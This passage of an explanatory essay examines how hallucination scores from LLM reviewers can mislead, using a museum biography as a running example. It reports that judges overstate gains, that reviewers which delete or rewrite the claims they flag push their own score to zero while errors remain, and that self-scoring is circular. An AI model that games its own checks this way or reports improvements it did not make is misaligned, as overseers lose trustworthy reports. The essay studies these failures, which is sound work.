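Suppose Renn's biography has 20 equally important items and each false claim contradicts one of them. The draft scores (15 − 10) ÷ 25 = 0.20, and the cut version scores (5 − 2) ÷ 21 = 0.14. If the reviewer had also removed the last false claim, the cut version would score 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, so five correct facts with no errors would rank above fifteen with five errors. Some museums might agree with that ranking, but the evaluator has to judge how much harm an error does when choosing the penalty.

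### Wrong answers and declined answers

The same judgment arises in tests made up of separate questions, where a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. A simple scoring rule is

score = share correct − k × share wrong,

where k is the penalty for a wrong answer and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets k at 4, so answering pays only above 80% confidence. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because the aim is to measure how they normally behave. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) instead states the rule in the prompt, for example that a wrong answer loses 3 points.

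Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score zero and come fourth of the 36 they tested. They also report accuracy, for comparison with other benchmarks, and a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right.

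These measures often rank models differently. The table shows three pairs, and each figure is a percentage of all questions. The SimpleQA results come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and the last pair comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of November 2026. Artificial Analysis doesn't list every figure for that pair, so the others are estimates calculated from its published scores.

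| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| KGHaluBench | Gemma-2-9B | 38.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 |
| KGHaluBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the credit for a right one. If a wrong answer loses four points and a right one gains one, both models would score worse than a model that declined every question. The KGHaluBench pair is the best case for declining, since Llama makes about half as many errors as Gemma without giving fewer correct answers. Choosing between Fable and Carbon is harder because Fable gives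 more correct answers but Carbon gives far fewer wrong ones. Carbon is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right. Its hallucination rate was 22%, while GPT-5's was 81% in Jackson and colleagues' results. But about 70% of the answers MiniCPM5-2B gave were wrong, compared with at most 56% for GPT-5.

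## How a falling score can come from the text or from the reviewer

Suppose the museum fixes both problems. Its reviewer now gives a yes-or-no verdict on each claim and is meant to flag only the false ones, and the revised pages keep all their correct content. The share of claims flagged can still fall either because the text contains fewer false claims or because the reviewer has become worse at detecting them.

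### The score equation

Let p be the true error rate, Se the reviewer's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. As in the first section, the expected score r adds the false claims flagged to the true claims flagged by mistake:

r = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p.

The first part, 1 − Sp, is the score that a text with no errors would get from false alarms alone. The bracket, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the number of points the score moves when the true error rate moves by one point.

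*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with solving the equation for p. A researcher who has Se and Sp from gold labels can use that solution to correct a score. Without gold labels, the museum has one equation with three unknowns (p, Se and Sp) for each score, and two equations with six unknowns when it compares two stages.

To see what can change between stages, write 0 for the draft and 1 for the final text, and imagine a reviewer that treats the final text exactly as it treated the draft. Its score would be p1 × Se0 + (1 − p1) × (1 − Sp0). The gap between the draft's score and this imaginary one comes entirely from the text, and the gap between the imaginary score and the real final score comes entirely from the reviewer. Adding the two gaps gives

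r1 − r0 = (Se0 + Sp0 − 1) × (p1 − p0) + p1 × (Se1 − Se0) − (1 − p1) × (Sp1 − Sp0).

The first term is the real change in the error rate, scaled by Youden's index for the draft. The second is the change in sensitivity, which matters more when the final text contains many false claims. The third is the change in specificity, weighted by the share of true claims. It has a minus sign because higher specificity means fewer false alarms, which lowers the score.

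The reviewer's sensitivity and specificity can change even if the museum keeps the same model and prompt. These rates describe how the reviewer performs on a particular body of text, and revision changes the text.

### One score, three outcomes

Suppose the museum runs its process on pages about two dozen engineers, which contain 1,400 claims both before and after review. The reviewer flags 420 claims in the drafts (30%) and 210 in the final pages (15%). Its specificity is 0.9 throughout and its sensitivity on the drafts is 0.8, so the drafts must contain 400 false claims. What the final pages contain depends on the reviewer's sensitivity at that stage:

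| | Drafts | Final, sensitivity holds | Final, sensitivity drops | Final, sensitivity drops further |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| False claims | 400 | 100 | 400 | 560 |
| False claims flagged | 320 | 80 | 110 | 126 |
| True claims flagged | 100 | 130 | 100 | 84 |
| Hallucination score | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| True error rate | 28.6% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 40% |
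| Change in score due to the text | | −15 points | 0 | +8 points |
| Change in score due to the reviewer | | 0 | −15 points | −23 points |

If the reviewer's sensitivity holds, the museum has removed three quarters of the errors. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.275, the museum has removed none, and if it has fallen to 0.225, the museum has added 160. The museum sees only the scores, which are the same in all three cases.

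Higher specificity can lower the score too. If the reviewer stopped raising false alarms, the score of the museum's drafts would fall from 30% to 22.9%, even though the drafts would contain the same errors.

A drop in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.275 is large, and the museum could reasonably argue that it is unlikely. But a smaller improvement in the score is easier to explain by a change in the reviewer's sensitivity. If the score had fallen only from 30% to 27%, a drop in sensitivity from 0.8 to about 0.7 would account for all of it.

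Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example where a small difference in a judge's accuracy on two versions of a product reverses the result. The judge passes 90% of the good outputs from the old version but 87% of those from the new one, and it fails 95% of the bad outputs from both. The share of outputs that are good rises from 63% to 65%, but the share that the judge passes falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

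### The case for trusting the direction

Developers who have never tested their reviewer still have a good argument. Perhaps the reviewer makes many mistakes, they can say, but it makes them at the same rate before and after revision. The second and third terms are then zero, and

r1 − r0 = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p1 − p0).

As long as Se + Sp exceeds 1, the score moves in the same direction as the true error rate, but by less, because Youden's index is below 1 for any imperfect reviewer. In the first outcome above, the error rate falls by 21.4 points and the score by only 15. The score also falls less in relative terms, by 50% compared with 75% for errors, because false alarms still count towards it when errors are removed. If this argument holds, the score can only understate the gain in accuracy.

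It requires the score to be the share of claims flagged, or at least to rise linearly with that share. The museum's original ratings of 60, 35 and 15 may not do either. There must also be enough claims that chance can't explain the fall.

The condition Se + Sp > 1 means that the reviewer flags a larger share of false claims than of true ones. If the sum is exactly 1, the score doesn't change with the error rate, and below 1 it falls as errors increase. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a judge that may not meet this condition. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its Youden's index (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25). At an index of 0.09, a 20-point fall in the true error rate would lower the score by less than 2 points.

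The hardest assumption to meet is that both rates stay the same. They would if the reviewer's verdict depended only on whether a claim is true, so that it was equally likely to flag the same mistake in a rough sentence and a polished one. This condition could obviously fail if the reviewer also edited the text.

The rates must also match on average over the claims in each version, which is harder than treating each claim consistently. Suppose a revision corrects 100 errors that the reviewer flags 90% of the time and turns 150 true claims into errors that it flags 30% of the time. If the reviewer flags 10% of true claims, as before, it flags 105 of these 250 claims in the draft and 55 in the final text. The final text has 50 more errors but 50 fewer flags, even though the reviewer treats each kind of claim the same way in both versions.

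### Whether reviewers' error rates stay the same

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the assumption on software agents, which use a language model to fix reported faults in code. Thirty-five agents attempted the same 250 faults, and software tests showed which fixes worked. Three language models then judged the fixes without seeing the test results. If a failed fix stands in for a false claim, sensitivity is the share of failed fixes that a judge rejects. Sensitivity ranged across agents from 31% to 98% for GPT-6 Sol and from 5% to 92.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of that spread reflects small samples and differences in which faults each agent failed to fix, but all three judges still treated agents differently when Li compared fixes for the same fault with the same test result. The judges were also more likely to accept failed fixes from more capable agents.

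Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions. On average, the judges overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points. For one update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a change in success rate of −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The change was +8.0 points when GPT-5 mini was the judge and +9.6 when GPT-6 Sol was, and both intervals excluded zero.

The judges were more reliable about the direction of a change than about its size. They got the direction wrong in 11 of 60 comparisons, but simulated judges with no bias toward any agent made about as many such errors, because many of the real differences were close to zero. The judges never scored a clear improvement as a clear decline. The tests are also an imperfect reference, and independent engineers have not yet reviewed the fixes.

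A clear reversal did occur with customer-service agents. In a retail setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's when measured by the final state of the shop's database, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. Under the shop's written policy, an agent shouldn't use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but Claude did so constantly. GPT-6 Sol often cited this rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations, while the database check didn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol was partly measuring compliance with the rule, so the first premise arguably failed along with the fourth.

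*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports the test closest to hallucination scoring. Six models were asked about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer that combined fixed rules with a language model flagged answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer looked excellent overall, with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable answers to one type of prompt and only 1 of 38 to another. These samples are too small to establish that the rates differ.

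In Crayton's larger check of 300 matched cases, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when a follow-up message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. When a second language model served as the reference, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both models. No person labeled the answers, so the study shows that two reviewers can disagree more under one prompt than another, but not which one was right.

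These results make the constant-error argument a reasonable guess when the improvement is large but a poor one when it is only a few points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns against assuming that a judge's error rates carry over from one agent to another. None of these studies compared a draft with its own revision, so they show that error rates can change with the text, but not how much they change when a draft is revised after review.

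### Why precise results don't settle it

Developers often support a falling score with a small p-value or a large number of runs. In the museum's example, if the claims are independent, a standard test of 420 flags against 210 gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ and a 95% interval of 12 to 18 points for the fall. Both calculations use only the flags, so the results are the same whether the museum removed 300 errors, removed none or added 160. The p-value is good evidence that the reviewer's flag rate changed. More pages would narrow the interval around 15 points but wouldn't show how much of the fall came from the text.

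Effect sizes have the same limitation. A common one divides the average change in score by the standard deviation of the individual changes. A reviewer that overlooks the same kind of error on every page produces score changes of similar size, so the standard deviation is small and the effect size is large. Gosmar and Dahl's effect size was large even though added disclaimers caused the scores to fall.

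Testing specialists would say that these statistics concern reliability, while the museum's announcement depends on validity. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) explains that evidence of reliability is about whether scores are consistent, for instance when a model grades the same answer again, while evidence of validity is about whether scores support the meaning people give them. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is reliable, but its readings are not valid measures of weight.

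Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied 12 language models that graded 2,377 student essays, at least three times each. One or two gradings were enough for a stable score. More gradings didn't make the models as accurate as trained people, and Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens a biased number". On a Portuguese-language exam marked out of 1,000, models that matched human graders' rankings about equally well gave average scores up to 219 points apart. Switching to another version of the same model could move the average by as much as 133 points, so a class could seem to get worse with no change in its essays. If the museum's provider updates the model between the first score and the last, the museum's hallucination score could likewise change even if its pages stay the same.

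Some measures of reliability hardly describe the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a common index of internal consistency and got 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. The index mostly reflected the set of answers that the judge graded.

Regrading old texts is a sensible way to detect an unannounced model update, but it won't reveal a drop in sensitivity on new texts. When Li's three judges graded the same fixes again, they repeated between 88% and 92% of their verdicts, even though error rates varied widely between agents.

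A reviewer can be consistent because it misses many errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring transaction agents in live use detected only about a fifth of their failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. Running it again on that batch might well produce another perfect score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not. The most stable judges scored 0.945 for ignoring the irrelevant edits but 0.319 for responding to the relevant ones.

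## How well a model detects false statements without outside evidence

The third premise requires a reviewer to tell true statements from false ones. How well it can do this depends on whether it has the correct answer, can search for evidence, or has only its training, like the museum's reviewer. Some very high agreement figures come from judges that had the correct answer, and those figures don't apply to a reviewer like the museum's.

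### When the judge has the answer

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, had five models answer short factual questions in one sentence each and used GPT-5 to mark the answers. To check GPT-5's marking, a person marked 50 answers per model for each of three kinds of question. The person and GPT-5 agreed on 98.0% of answers for questions with one correct answer, 99.3% for questions with several acceptable answers, and 100% for questions the researchers had made too vague to answer.

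When a question had a correct answer, GPT-5's prompt included it, so the model only had to judge whether two answers matched, such as "Robert Zimmerman" and "Bob Dylan". For vague questions like "When was that building constructed?", it had to decide whether the answering model had asked which building or had given a date. The 100% figure therefore doesn't measure GPT-5's knowledge of facts about the world.

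GPT-5 marks answers almost perfectly when it has an answer key, but people had already fact-checked that key. GPT-5 was much less reliable when it helped to write the key. It wrote the single-answer questions from an existing set of questions and answers, and annotators checked each one with Google. They accepted 497 of the 592 questions, edited 67 and rejected 28, so about one in six was wrong, ambiguous or unusable as GPT-5 had written it.

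Percentage agreement can also hide poor sensitivity. GPT-4.1 got 94.8% of the single-answer questions right, so a judge that accepted everything would be right about 95% of GPT-4.1's answers while catching no mistakes. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' memory using questions with reference answers, gives enough detail to calculate both error rates. People checked 300 of a judge's verdicts and found 92.67% of them correct. The published counts imply that the judge caught 88 of 95 wrong answers and accepted 190 of 205 correct ones, so its sensitivity and specificity were both about 93%. Youden's index is then 0.85, so the score would track the true error rate closely.

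*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that even when LLM judges are given a reference answer, they often fail to follow it if it conflicts with what they learned in training. Suppose the museum supplies 1899, from the burial register, as the year of Renn's death. A judge that learned 1898 from her obituary might still mark the correct year wrong. The experiments used artificially swapped references, some of them implausible, so judges may follow genuine ones more often.

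### Judging from memory

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with and without an answer key. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, affects a company's accounts for 2023. To mark an answer without the key, a judge has to know the accounting standard and calculate the year's expense, which is $7,875. Another 40 questions, on math and reasoning, came from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark.

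Six models answered all 200 questions. The researchers collected three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained any mistake. They excluded the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the rest. Each judge marked the answers once with no reference, once with its own answer as the reference and once with a correct answer written by a person.

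The table splits the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
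| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it couldn't answer, and most came close to guessing. A correct reference raised agreement with the experts on those questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. Having a reference also mattered more than the judge's size, since Qwen, a small model, agreed with the experts more often with the reference than GPT-4o did without one.

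If half of the answers are wrong, kappa equals Youden's index in the score equation. With GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16, a 20-point fall in the true error rate would then lower the score by only about 3 points. The margin of error on that kappa is 0.14, so the index could be close to zero, and the third premise barely holds here, even in its minimal form.

Even with a reference, the figures for questions the judges could answer are also well below the 98% in Goloburda and colleagues' study. Kappa and percentage agreement are different measures, but a kappa of 0.59 is only moderate. The gap is probably partly because the judges had to find any mistake in a long answer full of calculations, while GPT-5 had to compare one sentence with a name or a date. The museum's page is also a long text, like the answers the judges checked.

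A judge without a reference could write its own answer first and compare other answers with it. When GPT-4o did this to pick the correct one of two answers, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, because GPT-4o was comparing the answers with its own mistake. Model-written answer keys can cause the same problem in published benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied for their 40 questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

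These judges are old, and a current model would probably answer more of the finance questions correctly than GPT-4o, which got 68.1% right. That should make it a better judge of them, but extra ability only helps with questions that the model can now answer. A stronger model can work out the cost of a telephone lease from the rules, but it has no way to know the year Ada Renn died if the only correct record is in a box in the archive.

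Reported agreement between models and humans varies with how much knowledge a task needs. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared model and human verdicts on 20 datasets. Models were reliable on some tasks, such as judging mathematical reasoning, but agreement varied widely across the others. The study recommends checking a judge against human verdicts on the particular task before using it, since a model that judges algebra well may not judge biography well.

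### Familiar and obscure claims on one page

A museum page usually contains some claims that a model can check from memory and some that it can't. For example, ten pages might contain 200 claims about well-known history, such as when the first Tay Bridge collapsed, and 400 more obscure claims about the engineers. In this example, one claim in five is false in each group. The rates in this table are invented, but Youden's index for the obscure claims, at 0.15, is close to GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer.

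| | Well-known history | The engineers | All claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| False claims | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| False claims flagged | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| True claims flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 25% | 47% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% | 92% |

The third premise holds and the overall rates look tolerable, but if the museum corrects every false claim that the reviewer flags, 64 false claims remain, and 60 of them are about the engineers. Visitors came to read about the engineers, and they are least able to check those claims elsewhere.

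A test on a sample of well-known facts would also have misled the museum, because it would have measured a sensitivity of 90%, almost twice the sensitivity on the pages as a whole.

### Choosing among its own answers

Many pipelines rely on the assumption that a model can find mistakes in text it couldn't have got right the first time. This is a natural assumption because people often find checking easier than writing. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on models of that time, including GPT-4-turbo and several versions of LLaMA.

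Each model answered each question several times. The researchers scored one answer chosen at random to measure how well the model answers. They then showed the model all its answers, asked it to choose the best and scored its choice. If the model can recognize its better answers, the second score should be higher on average. The test included math problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and instruction-following tasks.

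Choosing produced no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 experiments. On trivia questions, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose. One of the two exceptions was LLaMA-2 70B, whose accuracy on trivia rose from 53.2% to 56.4%.

Choosing may still help in some cases. LLaMA-3 70B did slightly better on all four tasks when it chose, but on three of them the gain was only about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The design also limits how much choosing can help, because when a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, even a perfect judge can't improve on a random pick. A model might therefore flag many of its mistakes and still gain little by choosing.

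Stronger models appear to be better at recognizing their own mistakes. Goloburda and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. They then discarded answers, starting with the least confident, and measured how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved. On their scale, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 means discarding every wrong answer before any correct one. On single-answer questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.427, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.437, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.855.

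That is a good result for a judge with no reference. But GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong, so the score depends on few mistakes, and nearly all the questions were on subjects it knew. The score also measures only how well the model ranks its answers by confidence. A model could rank them well and still report 95% confidence in most of the wrong ones, and a reviewer that flags anything below 50% would then miss those errors.

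### Asking the same question several times

Consistency methods look for mistakes by checking whether a model gives the same answer twice. Manakul and colleagues introduced a well-known one, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe how methods of this kind work:

1. The evaluator puts the same question to the model several times, with a setting that lets the answers vary.
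2. A program compares the answers. Some programs look for shared words, and others use a second model to decide whether two answers contradict each other.
3. The evaluator flags the answer if the disagreement passes a chosen threshold.

The idea is that a model will keep repeating a fact it has learned, but will say something different each time if it is making one up.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "1831" and "She was born in 1831" count as the same answer. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in a group, and

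entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all groups).

Entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. Bouchard and Chauhan turn it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of answers).

Here is what might happen if the museum asked its writing model ten times when Renn was born and ten times when she died:

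| Question | Answers | Entropy | Confidence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Year of birth | 1831 six times, 1834 three times, 1829 once | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1831 |
| Year of death | 1898 ten times | 0 | 1 | 1899 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the method flags the correct year of birth and passes the wrong year of death. The model may have learned 1898 from the obituary, which other websites have copied. Because it isn't guessing, it repeats the same wrong date however often the museum asks, and more samples would only make the result look more certain.

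Goloburda and colleagues observed something similar with vague questions. Four of the five models asked for clarification less than 1% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.5% of the time. Instead, the models picked one interpretation and answered it, often consistently, so the methods for estimating uncertainty rated these answers as less uncertain than ordinary wrong answers.

Correct answers can also vary. If the museum asks eight times for one of Renn's bridges and the model names four real bridges twice each, confidence is only 0.33, although every answer is right. On Goloburda and colleagues' scale, semantic entropy averaged 0.589 across the five models for questions with one answer and 0.429 for questions with several. When they mixed single-answer questions with vague ones, it averaged 0.444. All three averages are better than chance, so the method detects some mistakes.

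Methods based on the consistency of a model's answers or on its word probabilities may detect more false statements than an LLM judge does. When Bouchard and Chauhan compared them on several sets of questions, these methods consistently beat judges that simply assessed the answer. The best individual method varied from one set to another, so they recommend combining several and using graded answers to set the weight of each. This requires grading far fewer answers than checking everything by hand.

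Consistency methods are most useful for deciding which claims a person should check first. The museum's volunteer could start with Renn's year of birth, where the answers disagree, and confirm it in a few minutes. But the volunteer would also have to check a sample of the consistent answers, because they include the wrong year of death.

### Detectors trained to find hallucinations

Researchers have also trained models to detect hallucinations from a question and an answer alone. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026), the detector chooses criteria that suit the question, weights them, scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each, and adds up the weighted scores. The researchers average several runs to reduce the effect of chance. They report that the detector consistently outperforms earlier methods.

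In one example, a detector checks the answer "Norway" to the question of which country held the 1948 Winter Olympics. The detector gives 60% of the weight to factual grounding and 20% each to temporal consistency and semantic precision. Its output identifies St. Moritz, Switzerland, as the location of the Games and gives the answer a score of 1 out of 10.

The verdict is right, but the criteria contribute little to it. The detector finds no problem with temporal consistency, which should mean a high score on that criterion. A 10 there and a 1 on each of the other two would have given a total of 2.8. The detector caught the error because it had learned about St. Moritz. It could produce an equally detailed assessment, with weights, on a question about Ada Renn without having learned any facts to check the answer against.

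The detector's training also relied on known answers. Yang and colleagues took questions with human-verified answers and had a model generate more answers, some of them wrong. A program scored each generated answer by its similarity to the verified one, and those scores served as training labels. People didn't have to label hallucinations, but they had already verified the correct answers. The labels are also rough, since an answer with a wrong date can still score as very similar to the verified one.

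Including wrong answers in the training has a theoretical justification. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical model, a detector trained only on true statements typically can't learn to recognize false ones, but adding false statements labeled as false makes detection possible. The result assumes that the labels are correct, and the paper leaves open whether detection remains possible when some are wrong, as some of Yang and colleagues' labels may well be.

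A detector can also score well because of how researchers tested it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined tests that use ROUGE to decide whether an answer is correct. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can count as a hallucination. When the researchers replaced ROUGE with methods closer to human judgment, the measured performance of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. Using only the length of an answer to detect hallucinations worked about as well as some complex detectors.

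That last finding is a problem for comparing scores before and after review, because reviewers often change a text's length. If a detector gives longer answers higher hallucination scores, a reviewer could lower the score by cutting Renn's biography in half, even if every statement it removed was true.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with RAGTruth, a dataset of labeled answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. Leading detectors did well on it largely because of an accidental pattern in the data. Once they controlled for this pattern, the detectors did no better than much simpler classifiers. On data unlike their training data, all the methods they analyzed performed close to chance. A detector with excellent published results could therefore have a Youden's index near zero on the museum's pages.

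Better test data would help, but it is hard to make. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues list the properties that a benchmark for detectors should have and find no existing benchmark that has them all. One of the largest gaps is in tests with long source documents, partly because annotating them by hand is laborious.

### When the judge can search

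A judge that can search may find answers it couldn't supply from memory. Jiang and colleagues distinguish their negative result from earlier work by Gou and colleagues, in which models used external tools to check and correct their first answers. The museum could let its reviewer search the web, or it could scan the archive and let the reviewer search the scans.

How much this helps depends on what the reviewer finds. Krumdick and colleagues didn't test search, but they did test what happens when a judge has references of different quality. These are the average results across their five judges, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

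| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| Correct answer written by a person | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Answer with a mistake added | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference did no harm, but one with a mistake was much worse than none. If search results affect a judge in the same way, and every search finds either a correct page or a mistaken one, the judge has to find the correct page a little more than half the time to do better than it would from memory. This estimate is crude because kappas don't average neatly and the researchers wrote their mistaken references to look convincing. Still, a reviewer that searches for Renn's year of death will probably find the obituary, and will then flag the correct date on the museum's page.

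A judge could avoid some errors from bad sources by questioning what it finds. Krumdick and colleagues saw cases in which a judge identified an error in the reference, overruled it and graded the answer correctly. But *Judging Against the Reference* describes overruling the reference as a failure. Overruling does harm unless the judge is more accurate than the source, and on an obscure subject the judge has little basis for determining whether it is.

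The verified GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as human-written ones, with overlapping margins of error. The museum could therefore have a model draft a list of facts about Renn and ask the volunteer to check it against the archive. This would take less time than writing the list from scratch, and the reviewer could use the list for every version of the page.

Without such a list, many searches about Renn will find nothing. The reviewer then needs a separate label for claims it can't check, which a single hallucination score doesn't provide.

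## When the reviewer edits the text it then scores

Suppose the museum's draft correctly gives 1899 as the year of Renn's death, but the reviewer has learned 1898 from her obituary and changes the date. When it scores the new version, it finds nothing wrong with the date. The score has improved, but the edit has introduced an error.

Scoring is circular when the same model, or the same set of beliefs, determines both what to change in a text and whether the change helped. Gosmar and Dahl's pipeline was circular because GPT-4o revised each text twice and then scored it. Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it may have learned the same error from the same source.

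The fourth premise is that the reviewer detects errors equally well before and after revision. This premise is doubtful when the reviewer scores text it has edited, because the remaining errors are mostly ones it missed or introduced.

### Deleting what the reviewer flags

Suppose two reviewers are each given the same text, with 100 claims, 30 of them false. Each reviewer deletes every claim it flags and then scores the rest. The first flags 18 of the false claims and 7 of the true ones. The second does no better than chance and flags a fifth of each kind, which is 6 false claims and 14 true ones.

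| | Useful reviewer | Chance reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| False claims flagged and deleted | 18 | 6 |
| True claims flagged and deleted | 7 | 14 |
| Claims left | 75 | 80 |
| False claims left | 12 | 24 |
| Hallucination score, before and after | 25% to 0% | 20% to 0% |
| True error rate, before and after | 30% to 16% | 30% to 30% |

The useful reviewer has nearly halved the error rate, while the chance reviewer has only made the text shorter. Both final scores are still zero, because each reviewer has already passed every claim that is left.

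On the final text, the useful reviewer's sensitivity fell from 60% to zero and its specificity rose from 90% to 100%. By the change equation, the improvement in the text accounts for only 7 points of the 25-point fall in its score, and for none of the 20-point fall in the chance reviewer's score.

A real model's error rates give a similar result. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. The model got 75.5% right. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. If it deleted every answer it rejected, its hallucination score would fall from about 9% to zero, while the true error rate would fall from 24.5% to about 18%.

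### When verdicts vary or the reviewer rewrites claims

The final score is exactly zero only if the reviewer gives the same verdict on a claim each time. At the other extreme, its two verdicts might be related only through whether the claim is true. The useful reviewer would then flag 60% of the 12 remaining false claims and 10% of the 63 true ones, for a score of 18%, while the chance reviewer's score would stay at 20%. Any change in score would then come only from the change in the text.

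Real reviewers are probably closer to the first extreme. The judges in Li's study of software agents gave the same verdict about nine times in ten when they graded the same fixes again. If a reviewer flags a tenth of the claims it first passed, the final score is 10% for both reviewers in the table. The chance reviewer's score has then halved, although the true error rate hasn't changed.

Rewriting is more common than deletion, and the result then depends on what the reviewer writes instead. When Gemma changed an answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the new answer was right roughly 28% to 40% of the time. Suppose the useful reviewer rewrites its 25 flagged claims and a third of the new versions are true. About 17 of the rewritten claims are then false, as are the 12 that the reviewer missed, so the text's error rate falls only from 30% to 29%. The hallucination score can still fall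 to zero, because the reviewer wrote the replacements from its own beliefs and is likely to accept them.

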